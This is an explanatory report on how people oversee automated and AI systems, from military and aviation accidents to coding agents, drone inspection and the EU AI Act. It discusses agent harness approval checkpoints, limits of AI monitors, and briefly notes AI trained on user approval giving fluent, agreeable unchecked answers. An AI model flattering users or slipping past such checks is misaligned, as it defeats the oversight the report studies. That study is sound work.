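In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and its crew had heard warnings of a possible attack. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

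The comparison suggests that training and doctrine influence which mistakes crews make. Patriot crews accepted wrong information from a machine, while the *Vincennes* crew acted against correct information. But a handful of accidents cannot show which approach is safer, especially when they happened 15 years apart and the crews faced different threats. To compare error rates, researchers would also need to know how often each service's crews made the right decision. It is also unclear whether the *Vincennes* crew distrusted Aegis. Under stress, they may have misread information they would have believed if they had read it correctly.

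*Machine Failing* (2024) offers another explanation, tracing accidents with both systems to the way the military buys and develops software. One example is a Patriot failure in the 1991 Gulf War, when an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a fix, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer long enough to cause a failure without restarting it. In that case the developers, rather than the operators, had the wrong mental model.

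### Hindsight and missing successes

An investigator who knows how a flight ended can easily see which warning mattered. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people consider an outcome more predictable when they already know it happened. Knowing the outcome also affects professionals' judgements of blame. In a 1991 study by Robert Caplan and colleagues, 112 anaesthetists reviewed cases in which a patient had been injured. When the researchers changed the injury from temporary to permanent but left the treatment the same, the share of reviewers who considered the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

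Investigators can counter hindsight bias by looking at how other people handled the same situation. After the crash of Air France Flight 447, the BEA studied earlier flights that had lost their speed readings. It found that those crews had also failed to react to the stall warning as expected, and tended to think it was false. The BEA concluded that another crew might well have ignored the early warnings as the Air France pilots did. This comparison is better evidence of problems with the warning and the training than the recording of one flight, because it does not depend on an investigator's view of what the pilots should have noticed.

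Those earlier crews landed safely, however, so a file of accidents only would leave them out. Suppose that 40 crews lose their speed readings, 30 ignore the stall warning and one of those 30 crashes. The investigators would be right to identify the ignored warning as a cause, but 29 other crews ignored it and survived. Even if the ten crews who responded all landed safely, that would not prove that responding helps. If they faced the same one-in-30 risk as the crews who ignored the warning, there would still be a 71 per cent chance that all ten would survive.

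Successful interventions could provide the missing evidence, but operators often do not report them fully. The BEA found that pilots' reports of incidents were frequently too imprecise to analyse. The Lion Air crew who landed safely did not record in the aircraft's log that the control column had kept shaking or that they had switched off the trim motor, so the next day's crew did not know what had saved the previous flight.

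### Complacency as an explanation

The NTSB called the Tempe operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". She certainly checked the road too little, since no reasonable standard would let her look away for 26.5 seconds on a city street. But calling this complacency does not explain why she looked away. She may have come to trust the car, grown bored, or been someone who would use a phone in any car.

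Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study safety and human error, objected in 2004 that investigators often use "complacency" as if naming a behaviour explained it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that experiments support related concepts, such as trust and situation awareness, and that these concepts help predict performance. Both sides have a point, because experiments can show that people check a more reliable machine less, but someone investigating a single crash has to infer its cause from what is known about other people.

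Uber's videos could have helped explain why the operator looked away from the road. If she watched the road when she drove manually but looked at her phone when the system was on, automation would be a likely cause. If most of her colleagues also looked away, the problem would probably lie in the job, but if she was the only one, her own habits would be a better explanation. Comparing driving with and without automation would also test the NTSB's claim that overreliance explained the San Antonio driver's distraction, since drivers also look at navigation screens in cars without automation.

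### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that people often blame the nearest human for a failure that person had little power to prevent. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Air France 447 is one of her examples.

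Kahn and colleagues describe an extreme case, the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices. Those in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of these people were thieves than that the software was wrong. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

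How investigators rank causes can have a similar effect, even though the NTSB does not assign legal blame. In Tempe, it named only the operator's inattention as the probable cause, although Volvo's emergency braking would probably also have prevented the crash if Uber had left it on.

However, Elish's argument rests on selected cases, so it cannot show how often operators take the blame unfairly. Companies sometimes take much of the blame. In 2021, for example, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge over the 737 MAX. Kahn and colleagues observe that people often blame the software when automated cars crash, and warn that this can distract from how drivers use the software.

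Operators can also deserve blame. The Tempe operator broke a company rule against using a phone and would have had enough time to act if she had been watching. Uber's oversight was poor, but neither party's failure excuses the other, because more than one party can be fully at fault for the same accident. Elish's argument is stronger for the Lion Air pilots, who had to correct software that Boeing had not told them about.

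## Surveys and interviews

Researchers who study operators at work can ask them what they believe, which accident investigators often have to guess. Operators can say what they think a machine does, why they skip a check and what they do before the machine starts. Logs may not record any of this. But operators cannot report a lapse they never noticed, and they may misremember, like the pilots who recalled signs of an engine fire that had not been there.

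### A scale of trust and a scale of complacency

Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published one of the most widely used trust questionnaires in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Some statements express trust, such as "The system is reliable", and others express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of citation patterns, lists the questionnaire among the field's leading references.

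Jian and colleagues built the scale from words people associate with trust. One group rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust in people, in machines and in general. Another group judged how similar pairs of words were, and the researchers turned the resulting clusters into statements. This is good evidence that the statements cover what people mean by trust, but not that someone with a high score will check a machine less. Some statements also suit people better than machines, and a drone operator may not know how to answer one about the system's "integrity".

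The second questionnaire measures how prone a person is to complacency about machines in general. Merritt and colleagues wrote it in 2019 to replace a scale from 1993, which included statements about video recorders and cash machines. They gave ten new statements to 475 online workers and found that the answers formed two groups. Five statements concern handing work over, such as "Automation should be used to ease people's workload", and five concern monitoring, such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time". The correlation between scores on the two groups was only 0.14, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The scores were therefore almost unrelated, and people who like to delegate do not necessarily object to monitoring.

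To validate the scale, the researchers asked the same workers to imagine being very busy in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car, and to say how often they would monitor the automation. Those who considered monitoring a waste of time said they would do it less often (correlation −0.38). Scores on the statements about handing work over barely predicted how often workers said they would monitor.

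The test compares one set of answers with another and doesn't measure anyone's actual monitoring. Someone who has just called monitoring a waste of time may want to sound consistent. The lack of behavioural data matters because, in the 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a complacency scale caught more of a machine's failures than low scorers did. Even if the new scale predicted real behaviour as well as it predicted imagined behaviour, it would be a poor way to choose operators. With a correlation of that size, about 62 per cent of the half of applicants most dismissive of monitoring would also be in the half who monitor least, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

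### Railway signallers who understood their system

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, compared experienced operators' answers with what they did at work. They studied 21 British railway signallers who each had at least five years' experience of Automated Route Setting. This system sets each train's route from the timetable and decides which late train goes first, but does not show which route it will set next. A signaller who expects a bad decision can set the route before the system does or switch the system off for a stretch of track.

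A researcher sat with each signaller for 90 minutes and recorded every five seconds whether he was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling. Afterwards, the signaller rated his agreement with 19 statements, including "I understand how ARS works" and "I trust ARS". Signallers spent 48 per cent of their time only monitoring and 9 per cent intervening, but these shares varied widely between individuals, even at the same workstation with nearly the same trains.

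The researchers compared the eight signallers who intervened least for their workstation with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened less said they understood the system better and trusted it more. The test results imply large differences, about 1.5 standard deviations for understanding and 1.4 for trust. With only 13 people, though, the true difference in understanding could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.7 standard deviations. Ratings of the system's competence did not distinguish the two groups, and no rating distinguished signallers who monitored a lot from those who monitored little.

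Chance could explain the result for any single statement, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The researchers compared groups on 19 statements for each of three kinds of activity, making 57 comparisons. About three would normally pass the usual statistical threshold if no real differences existed. Nine passed, seven of them for intervention.

The study also does not show which came first, understanding the system or intervening less. Understanding the system may help signallers see when they can leave it alone, but signallers who leave it alone may simply assume that they understand it. The researchers did not test the signallers' understanding, and the airline pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment were often unaware of gaps in their own. The researchers also did not judge whether each intervention was necessary, so signallers who intervened less may have been relying on the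 system appropriately or missing its mistakes.

Balfe and colleagues suggest that understanding matters more in real control rooms than in laboratories because real systems are already reliable. This is plausible, since signallers all agreed that the system performed well in normal conditions, and that shared view cannot explain differences in their behaviour. A railway that wanted fewer unnecessary interventions could test this by showing some signallers the next planned route and comparing their interventions and delays with those of the rest.

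### What AI users say about checking

Surveys can reach far more people than a researcher can time in person. In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information, such as programmers and teachers) who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The workers described 936 tasks they had done with it and said whether they had thought critically about each, for example by refining their request or checking the answer.

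Respondents who were more confident that the AI could do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident that they could do it themselves reported more. In Lee and Moray's model, the balance between trust and self-confidence influences whether people hand over work. The survey suggests that this balance may also affect how carefully people review the work they have handed over.

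However, these are associations between answers. People may trust AI most on easy tasks that need little thought, and confident people may describe their own thinking more generously. Raising workers' self-confidence could backfire if they are poor judges of the task.

Another 2025 survey, led by Nicole Gillespie at the University of Melbourne with the consulting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66 per cent said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56 per cent said they had made work mistakes because of AI. The 66 per cent can include both employees who seldom skip a check and employees who never check, so it does not measure what share of AI output goes unchecked. Some of the unchecked output may not have needed checking, such as a list of ideas for a team lunch.

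### How people explain their own lapses

Interviewers can ask people the reasons for their behavior. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, which someone who saw only the logs might call complacency.

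Many of the developers interviewed did their supervising before and after the agent worked. Before starting an agent, they listed files it must not delete, agreed a plan with it or split the job into pieces small enough to test. Afterwards, they reviewed the code. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him or her to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes made only for a demonstration. Both adjusted their effort to the stakes, in line with the checking rule.

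Developers also explained why their reviews fell short. They found an agent's code harder to follow than their own, and whenever the agent fixed one problem, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. In terms of the checking rule, working with an agent made each check take more effort. The developers were heavy users, and 12 of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, so other developers may supervise agents differently.

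People do not always notice their lapses as they happen. Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. Some had done so deliberately. One knew it was a bad habit and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". A third noticed only when the AI cited an article that did not exist.

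The interviewees named several causes for their lapses, including time pressure, low stakes and a run of good results. One checked the AI's work at first but stopped after deciding it was doing a good job. Another watched YouTube while an agent worked. They also described lapses in which they appeared to be engaged, such as approving commands or repeatedly telling the agent to fix something without considering what it had done.

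These accounts come from 12 people, eight of them students, and they omit an important kind of lapse, in which someone accepts a wrong answer and never finds out. People can't report mistakes they don't know they made, so interviews overrepresent deliberate shortcuts and errors that were discovered. A person who sincerely believes they have checked will ignore a reminder to check, so a designer who relied on interviews alone might expect too much from reminders and discipline.

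When the researchers interviewed participants after the coding experiment, they had the advantage of knowing which code was wrong. One participant had assumed that the code was correct because it passed the supplied checks. Another had considered what those checks could not show, noticed that the supplied example left out one of the requirements, tested that requirement and found a fault.

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked each task. These ratings were somewhat informative, unlike their confidence, which was high whether or not they had fixed the defect. People rated themselves higher on tasks where they had spent longer than usual for them, although the correlation was only 0.26. But people who gave higher ratings overall did not generally spend longer than others. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed another, and they rated their checking an average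 of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught. A manager should therefore pay more attention when a reviewer's rating falls below their own average than when it is lower than a colleague's.

### How closely stated trust matches reliance

Trust questionnaires do not predict reliance well enough for companies to use them in place of records of behaviour. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had measured both trust and reliance, which it calls "dependence". The average correlation across people was "quite low", so people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more.

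*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports much stronger links, but it calculates them differently. People repeatedly rated their trust in an AI assistant and decided whether to take its advice. The correlation between trust and how often they switched to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the task. The correlation between trust and how often they accepted wrong advice was between 0.50 and 0.78. The study grouped all the decisions by trust level and compared the groups' averages, which removes most of the differences between people.

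Suppose 500 drone operators rate their trust from 1 to 5, with 100 at each level. Operators at level 1 approve an average of 40 per cent of flight plans without review, and the average rises by five points per level to 60 per cent at level 5. Within each level, individual operators' rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. The correlation between trust and the five averages is 1, but the correlation between trust and the 500 individual rates is only 0.33. The averages are therefore useful for predicting how a large group will behave if its trust rises, but not much help in identifying an operator who approves everything.

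The link between trust and reliance can also look strong because both are self-reported. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a study of an autonomous system that can ask its human supervisor for assistance, participants rated their trust in the system and their reliance on it. Stated reliance rose by 0.63 points for each extra point of trust. This shows that people see the two as related, but someone who reports relying on a machine may still check it often.

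### Why the correlation is often weak

Reliance has many causes besides trust. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists the automation's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and earlier experience with the machine. Workload and company rules also affect reliance. An operator who trusts the drones may still review every plan because the company requires it.

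Measurement error weakens the correlation further. Psychologists estimate the effect with this formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of the trust score × consistency of the behaviour measure).

Consistency is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects lasting differences between people. If the true correlation is 0.6, and consistency is 0.8 for the trust score and 0.5 for one shift's behaviour, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.38. Behaviour can vary this much in practice. Balfe and colleagues observed one signaller at the same workstation on two days when trains were running smoothly, and he intervened far more on one day than the other. Observing each operator over several shifts would reduce this problem.

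The questions may also be too general. "I trust the drones" covers their flying, their batteries and their ability to find leaks, while researchers may only want to know whether people accept a "clear" result on a frosty morning. If nearly everyone at a company gives the system 4 out of 5, the scores vary too little to explain why some people check more than others.

Studies that follow the same people over time avoid some of these problems, because they compare each person's ratings with that person's earlier ones. Lee and Moray's 1994 model accounted for most of the variance in reliance, but it also included each person's previous use of the automation, so habit may explain much of the model's fit.

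### Teams that measure only trust

A company that measures trust only by questionnaire cannot tell whether a change in the score is good or bad. Suppose a new display raises drone operators' average trust from 3.4 to 4.1 out of 5, while the drones perform as before. The score would be the same whether operators now catch 60 per cent of planted faults instead of 80, which makes supervision worse, or catch as many as before and waste less time on sound pipe, which makes it better.

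Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that researchers who record how often operators accept a machine's output must also know whether the output was right, because people rely on a machine appropriately only if they can tell its good advice from its bad. Of the 22 studies they reviewed that measured appropriate reliance, 20 also collected subjective ratings. Companies can likewise keep their questionnaires and add a count of how often operators accept wrong output and reject correct output.

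A trust rating of 4 out of 5 can't be compared with a machine's performance, so nobody can say whether it is too high. The company could instead ask, "Out of ten leaks on a frosty morning, how many would the drones find?" If operators say eight and tests show two, the company knows how much they overestimate the drones in frost, and that it needs to explain the effect of frost to them. It should ask separately about mild weather, since an operator who gives the same answer for both probably does not know that frost matters.

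Operators also need to be able to answer honestly. Someone who admits to approving plans unread may expect a reprimand, so a company that wants to hear about shortcuts should collect these answers anonymously and keep them out of performance reviews. The company then can't link one person's answers to their behaviour, but it can still learn, for example, that half the team has no time to read the plans.

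## What the evidence implies for design and operation

Rules for supervision have to match the cause of the problem, such as too little time or a wrong idea of what the machine can do. The table gives rules for each of the four features of operators, with separate columns for what designers build and what employers do once the machine is in use.

| Feature | Design rule | Operating rule | Kind of evidence | Main cost |
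|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | Send people only decisions where a check can change the result, in short batches | Change tasks every 20 to 30 minutes, and set the number of machines per operator by how long reviews take | Laboratory experiments on vigilance and competing tasks; clinicians' records | More staff, or fewer machines per operator |
| Heuristics | Show the cue that predicts errors, such as frost, beside the evidence, and give the odds of an alarm being real as counts | Share error rates from everyone's records, and tell operators quickly whether they were right | Theory; laboratory experiments with feedback | Finding out the right answers, for example by digging where the software found nothing |
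| Automation bias | Show the evidence, record the operator's answer, then show the machine's | Plant test cases, and keep the reviewer separate from anyone who gains by approval | Laboratory experiments on advice; reasoning about incentives | Slower decisions that operators dislike |
| Mental models | Show what the machine will do next and where it tends to fail | Practise unusual situations and unaided work, and explain where each update changes the errors | Simulator studies of pilots and nuclear operators; accident investigations | Training time and delayed updates |

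Several experiments support asking for the operator's answer before showing the system's, but the case for separating the reviewer from whoever gains by approval rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. Most experiments also tested a single rule for about an hour, so they can't show how several rules would work together over months. A company that adopts these rules should measure the results itself.

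### What reaches the operator, and how

Under the checking rule, a decision should go to a person when an error would be serious and the person has a fair chance of finding it. A program can reject any flight plan that passes within 30 metres of a power line, because this requires only measurement. A drone can photograph a blurred stretch again without asking, because the worst result is a wasted minute. Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting such limits in advance so that people can focus on decisions that need their attention.

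In a software agent, designers can put these limits in the harness, the program that turns a language model's output into actions. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that approval checkpoints in the harness govern how much an agent can do on its own. They also warn that when many agents interact, the work of overseeing them can grow faster than people can intervene.

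Designers should limit how many decisions an operator gets each hour based on how long each one takes. If a decision takes two minutes and the operator keeps 20 minutes of every hour free for surprises, the limit is 20 decisions an hour. If the machine sends 60, the operator has 40 seconds for each. When requests pile up, the machine should still wait for approval before any irreversible action.

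Reviewing related decisions together can save time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and show all its changes at once, so that the reviewer can judge how they fit together. This suits a coding agent working on a copy of a program, but actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a company's data, need their own approval beforehand.

The operator should see the evidence before the machine's advice, because seeing the advice first can bias their judgement towards it. This form of cognitive forcing takes time, so designers should reserve it for decisions where the operator's judgement adds something.

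A request for approval should also contain something the operator can check. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) proposes that every consequential choice include the condition under which it would have gone the other way. For example, the pipeline software might recommend closing a valve because pressure has fallen by 8 per cent in ten minutes, and add that it would have recommended sending a crew if the fall had been under 3 per cent. The operator can then check the pressure gauge. Software could invent a condition, but unlike a bare assurance, a false condition can fail a test. Lumbroso presents examples from his own projects as illustrations, so the proposal still needs a controlled experiment.

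When a system signals doubt, it should also show the operator the next step, such as "take another photograph" or "ask an engineer", because a percentage alone leaves the operator to work that out.

When a machine hands over control, it should first put itself in a safe state, then alert the operator with a sound or vibration. The screen should show the cause of the problem before its consequences, which the Air France pilots' display did not do. Lumbroso describes a convention for coding agents that would also help here, in which each report on finished work lists what the agent did not verify. A drone that hands over in gusty wind could show that it has not confirmed its height. Designers should allow enough time for the slowest operators they expect to take over.

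Before an update, the company should run both versions on the same past cases and list the errors that only the new one makes. Operators who are told only that the new version is "more accurate" won't know where to look for these errors. Operators can practise on those cases and review more of the machine's work for the first few weeks. If the new errors are too scattered for anyone to learn, the company may do better to delay the update.

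### Running the system

Mitchell and colleagues have compiled an inventory of ways to support people who oversee AI agents. It has six groups:

- friction that makes people think before they approve
- choices about which decisions need approval
- monitoring of how well oversight works
- training
- workload and scheduling
- the design of the overseer's job

The inventory draws on earlier research and adds some new proposals, such as tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident as its user tires. Mitchell and colleagues did not test the measures, but they make a good argument that breaks, rotation, separate roles, planted errors and later audits keep working when the overseer's judgement is failing. A reminder to think carefully depends on attention that a tired person lacks, while a scheduled break happens whether or not the person notices being tired.

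People can rotate between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. Unaided practice should include mental tasks as well as manual control, because the airline pilots in Casner's study had kept their control skills better than their navigation skills. Mitchell and colleagues add that without such practice, a company may eventually have nobody who understands the work well enough to oversee it.

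The person who reviews a machine's output should not benefit when it passes review. At the pipeline company, a manager who pays for repair crews saves money whenever someone dismisses a flag, and a manager with a flight target benefits when plans are approved. The operator who reviews the flags and plans should report to neither manager. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend dropping output targets, which reward people for checking less.

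A company can watch for signs of failing attention, such as review times that fall while approvals stay the same. But people also get faster with practice, so planted test cases are better evidence. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. These triggers have to allow for misses that happen by chance. Suppose an operator who finds 80 per cent of faults sees 20 test images a day. Chance alone would produce three misses in a row on about one day in nine. That is acceptable for triggering a ten-minute break, but retraining should depend on several weeks of results.

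Operators also need contact with people outside the control room. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight depends on relations among the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people it affects. On the pipeline, an operator could tell the developers that a stream keeps causing false flags, and residents who smell gas could report a leak that both the software and the operator missed. Banks offers a theory without measuring its effect, but these contacts give the company correct answers it would otherwise lack.

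### Oversight of the drones from start to finish

Suppose the pipeline company designs its supervision around these rules. The eight drones fly five 20-minute rounds a day. Together they photograph 200 stretches of pipe per round, or 1,000 a day, of which two have a real fault. The software flags 40 stretches a day and catches 90 per cent of faults, so on average it flags 1.8 real faults a day and misses 0.2. These figures and those below are assumptions, which the company would replace with its own measurements.

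A round would go like this:

1. A program rejects flight plans that break fixed limits on wind, battery and distance from obstacles. The operator reviews the two or so plans that pass near houses or power lines.
2. While the drones fly, the operator watches the map and does no other work. A drone in trouble climbs to a safe height and hovers before it offers the controls, or lands if its battery is low.
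3. After the drones land, the operator judges 20 images without the software's answers. The software flagged eight of them. Another eight are unflagged images about which it was least sure, and four are test images with artificial faults.
4. The screen then shows the software's answer, the ground temperature and last month's image. If the two answers differ, the operator looks again before deciding.
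5. The screen identifies the test images, and the operator sends crews to the stretches that still look faulty.

The operator's eight-hour shift has this time budget:

| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Briefing and setting the day's goals | 20 |
| Reviewing 10 flight plans | 20 |
| Watching five rounds of flights | 100 |
| Judging 100 images | 100 |
| Looking again at about 50 images | 50 |
| Arranging about six crew visits | 30 |
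| Practice without the software | 30 |
| Going over results of tests and earlier digs | 20 |
| Breaks | 60 |
| Kept free for emergencies | 50 |
| Total | 480 |

The operator could practice flying by hand in calm weather one day and planning a route the next. Each round includes about 30 minutes of image review, including second looks. About 22 of every 100 images contain a real or artificial fault, so the operator is not searching for something very rare.

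Suppose the operator correctly identifies 90 per cent of the faults that the software flags and 80 per cent of the unflagged faults in the images shown. Suppose also that half the faults the software misses are in the images it was least sure about, which the operator is shown. In 100 days there are 200 faults. The software flags 180, and the operator wrongly dismisses 18 of them. Of the 20 faults the software misses, the operator is shown ten and overlooks two, and never sees the other ten. The company should expect to miss 18 + 2 + 10 = 30 faults in 100 days.

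The table compares this design with two simpler ones, assuming that the operator sends a crew to 5 per cent of the sound stretches they are shown and is equally accurate in both designs that include a review.

| Arrangement | Faults missed in 100 days | Unneeded crew visits in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| A crew goes to every flagged stretch, with no review | 20 | about 3,820 |
| The operator reviews flagged images only | 38 | about 190 |
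| The operator reviews flagged and unflagged images | 30 | about 390 |

The company would miss the fewest faults with no reviewer, because the operator finds eight faults that the software missed but dismisses 18 that it caught. However, the operator also avoids 3,430 crew visits, which saves about $1.7 million at $500 per visit. Review therefore pays unless the ten extra missed faults would cost more than about $170,000 each. A leak beside a village could easily cost more, so the company should send a crew to every flag near houses and let the operator filter the rest.

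Showing the operator the 40 unflagged images a day prevents eight missed faults in 100 days. It requires about 200 extra crew visits and 67 hours of the operator's time, which together cost roughly $13,000 per fault if the operator's time is valued at $60 an hour. Without these images, the operator would also know that the software had flagged everything except the tests, and so could no longer judge independently.

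The company can check its assumption about the operator's accuracy by marking half the test images as flagged when it shows the software's answers. An operator as accurate as assumed would find about 85 of the 100 artificial faults in a five-day week. If the operator found only 60, and did equally badly on real faults, the company would miss about 86 real faults in 100 days instead of 30.

Test images added after the flight do not test the software. To test the whole system, the company could cool patches of ground above intact pipe, in both mild and frosty weather, and count how many the software flags and how many the operator reports. It should repeat this test after every update.

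### What official rules ask

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a separate article on human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition with the wording as of 27 July 2026, sets out what providers must enable an overseer to do:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
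- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar

For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

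Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, but awareness of it alone is a weak remedy. In Skitka's experiment, students who had learned about the bias still followed 43 per cent of wrong instructions. The law allows stronger measures because oversight has to be in proportion to the risk. But the article does not set a detection rate that overseers must reach, so a provider could supply an override button and a warning without showing that people catch errors. Having a second person confirm a match also adds less protection if both people see the software's answer first.

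None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, postponed them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring software. For AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The regulation also weakened a duty on training. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must support staff in learning about it, but need not guarantee a particular level of knowledge.

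The US Department of Defense regulates autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, which it revised in 2023. Commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about using force, and the weapons must be rigorously tested. According to a department summary, a weapon must also have performed well under realistic conditions. The directive does not cover unarmed machines, so it would not apply to inspection drones even if the army flew them.

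Critics object to the phrase about human judgement. Human Rights Watch (2023) says the revision missed an opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association, a US policy group, notes that it again left "appropriate levels" unexplained. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, points out that the phrase has been central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, so changing it would have been very significant. The phrase is flexible enough to fit both a missile defence system with seconds to respond and a slow patrol boat, but a designer can't use it to judge whether the one minute a Patriot crew had in 2003 was enough.

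Research on operators could guide the design and operation of autonomous systems. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust between people and machines directly. Most focused on technical features, such as explanations and reliability. Tests of a weapon under "realistic conditions" should include tired crews, false alarms and little time.

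Rules on driver monitoring are more specific. EU law has required distraction warning systems in new types of car since July 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who looks down, for example at a phone in their lap, for more than 3.5 seconds. This is stricter than the five seconds Ford's system allowed in the 2024 crashes. However, such a rule does not require a warning when a driver watches an obstacle approach and waits for the car to brake, as some of the Volvo drivers did.

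### Whether to keep a person in the loop

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can avoid the restrictions on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. In Green's view, discretion does not solve the problem, because people often use it badly. London police judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode advice to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

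The policies that ask for "meaningful" involvement do not define the term, but Green finds three common elements: authority to override the machine, an understanding of how it works, and attention to all the relevant information. He argues that people already have the authority and use it poorly, that explanations can make them trust wrong answers, and that automation bias persists after training.

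Green also objects that a human overseer makes a flawed system look acceptable. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, because judges could use their discretion. It then upheld a man's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. As Green points out, a score that cannot change any decision is not worth using. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, and their chief blamed poor investigative work. Green places more responsibility on the chief and the companies that supplied the system, because they chose to use or sell an unreliable product.

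Green wants agencies to justify a system before they adopt it. An agency would have to show in a written report that the decision suits an algorithm, that the algorithm is trustworthy and that people can oversee it as planned. Researchers would test the planned oversight with members of the public and then with professionals. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report, and the agency would keep monitoring the system afterwards. Green would let a good algorithm decide mostly alone when the decision needs little discretion, and would have people decide without the algorithm when it is poor and the decision needs a lot of discretion.

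The case for testing first is strong, because the drone figures show that adding a reviewer, which seems an obvious safeguard, can increase the number of missed faults. But human overseers can still catch errors. Green himself cites a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he accepts that cognitive forcing can help. Programmers in the 2026 coding experiment fixed 39 per cent of silent defects. That is too few for a company to rely on review alone, but much better than nothing if the company also limits the damage that the remaining defects can do.

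Mitchell and colleagues agree that oversight often fails and conclude that developers and employers should support it properly. One of the three objections they answer is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. The difference is real, but the programmers in the coding experiment improved between rounds, after seeing their results. People may well adapt if they learn about their mistakes, but in ordinary use they often cannot.

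Mitchell and colleagues think better explanations and records are necessary but won't solve the problem alone, because someone still needs the time and skill to read them. They also think training AI to behave as people want will not remove the need for oversight soon. Developers often train systems on users' approval, and users may approve fluent, agreeable answers that they have not checked.

Some designers prefer to automate the checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, concludes that claims are easier to audit when an automatic verifier determines whether they are correct. A proof assistant, for example, is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof without fatigue. Such checks are less common in other fields. The survey found released code for 83 per cent of the 24 working research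 systems it examined, but the records needed to reproduce a run for only 38 per cent.

An automatic check covers only what someone has specified. The silent defects in the coding experiment passed the supplied tests because those tests left out some requirements. Reid and colleagues consider software unusually suitable for agents because programs can verify much of the output and errors show up quickly. Legal work, by contrast, needs a qualified person to assess it. A second AI can judge less well-defined cases, but it will miss some. Anthropic's missed 17 per cent of its test cases.

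Limiting what a system can do is a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance. A drone with no connection to the valves cannot close one by mistake, however tired its operator is. But it also can't stop a gas leak at night while the operator is dealing with another emergency. The company has to weigh the harm from a wrong closure against the harm from a slow response, and might let the system reduce the pressure but not shut off the gas.

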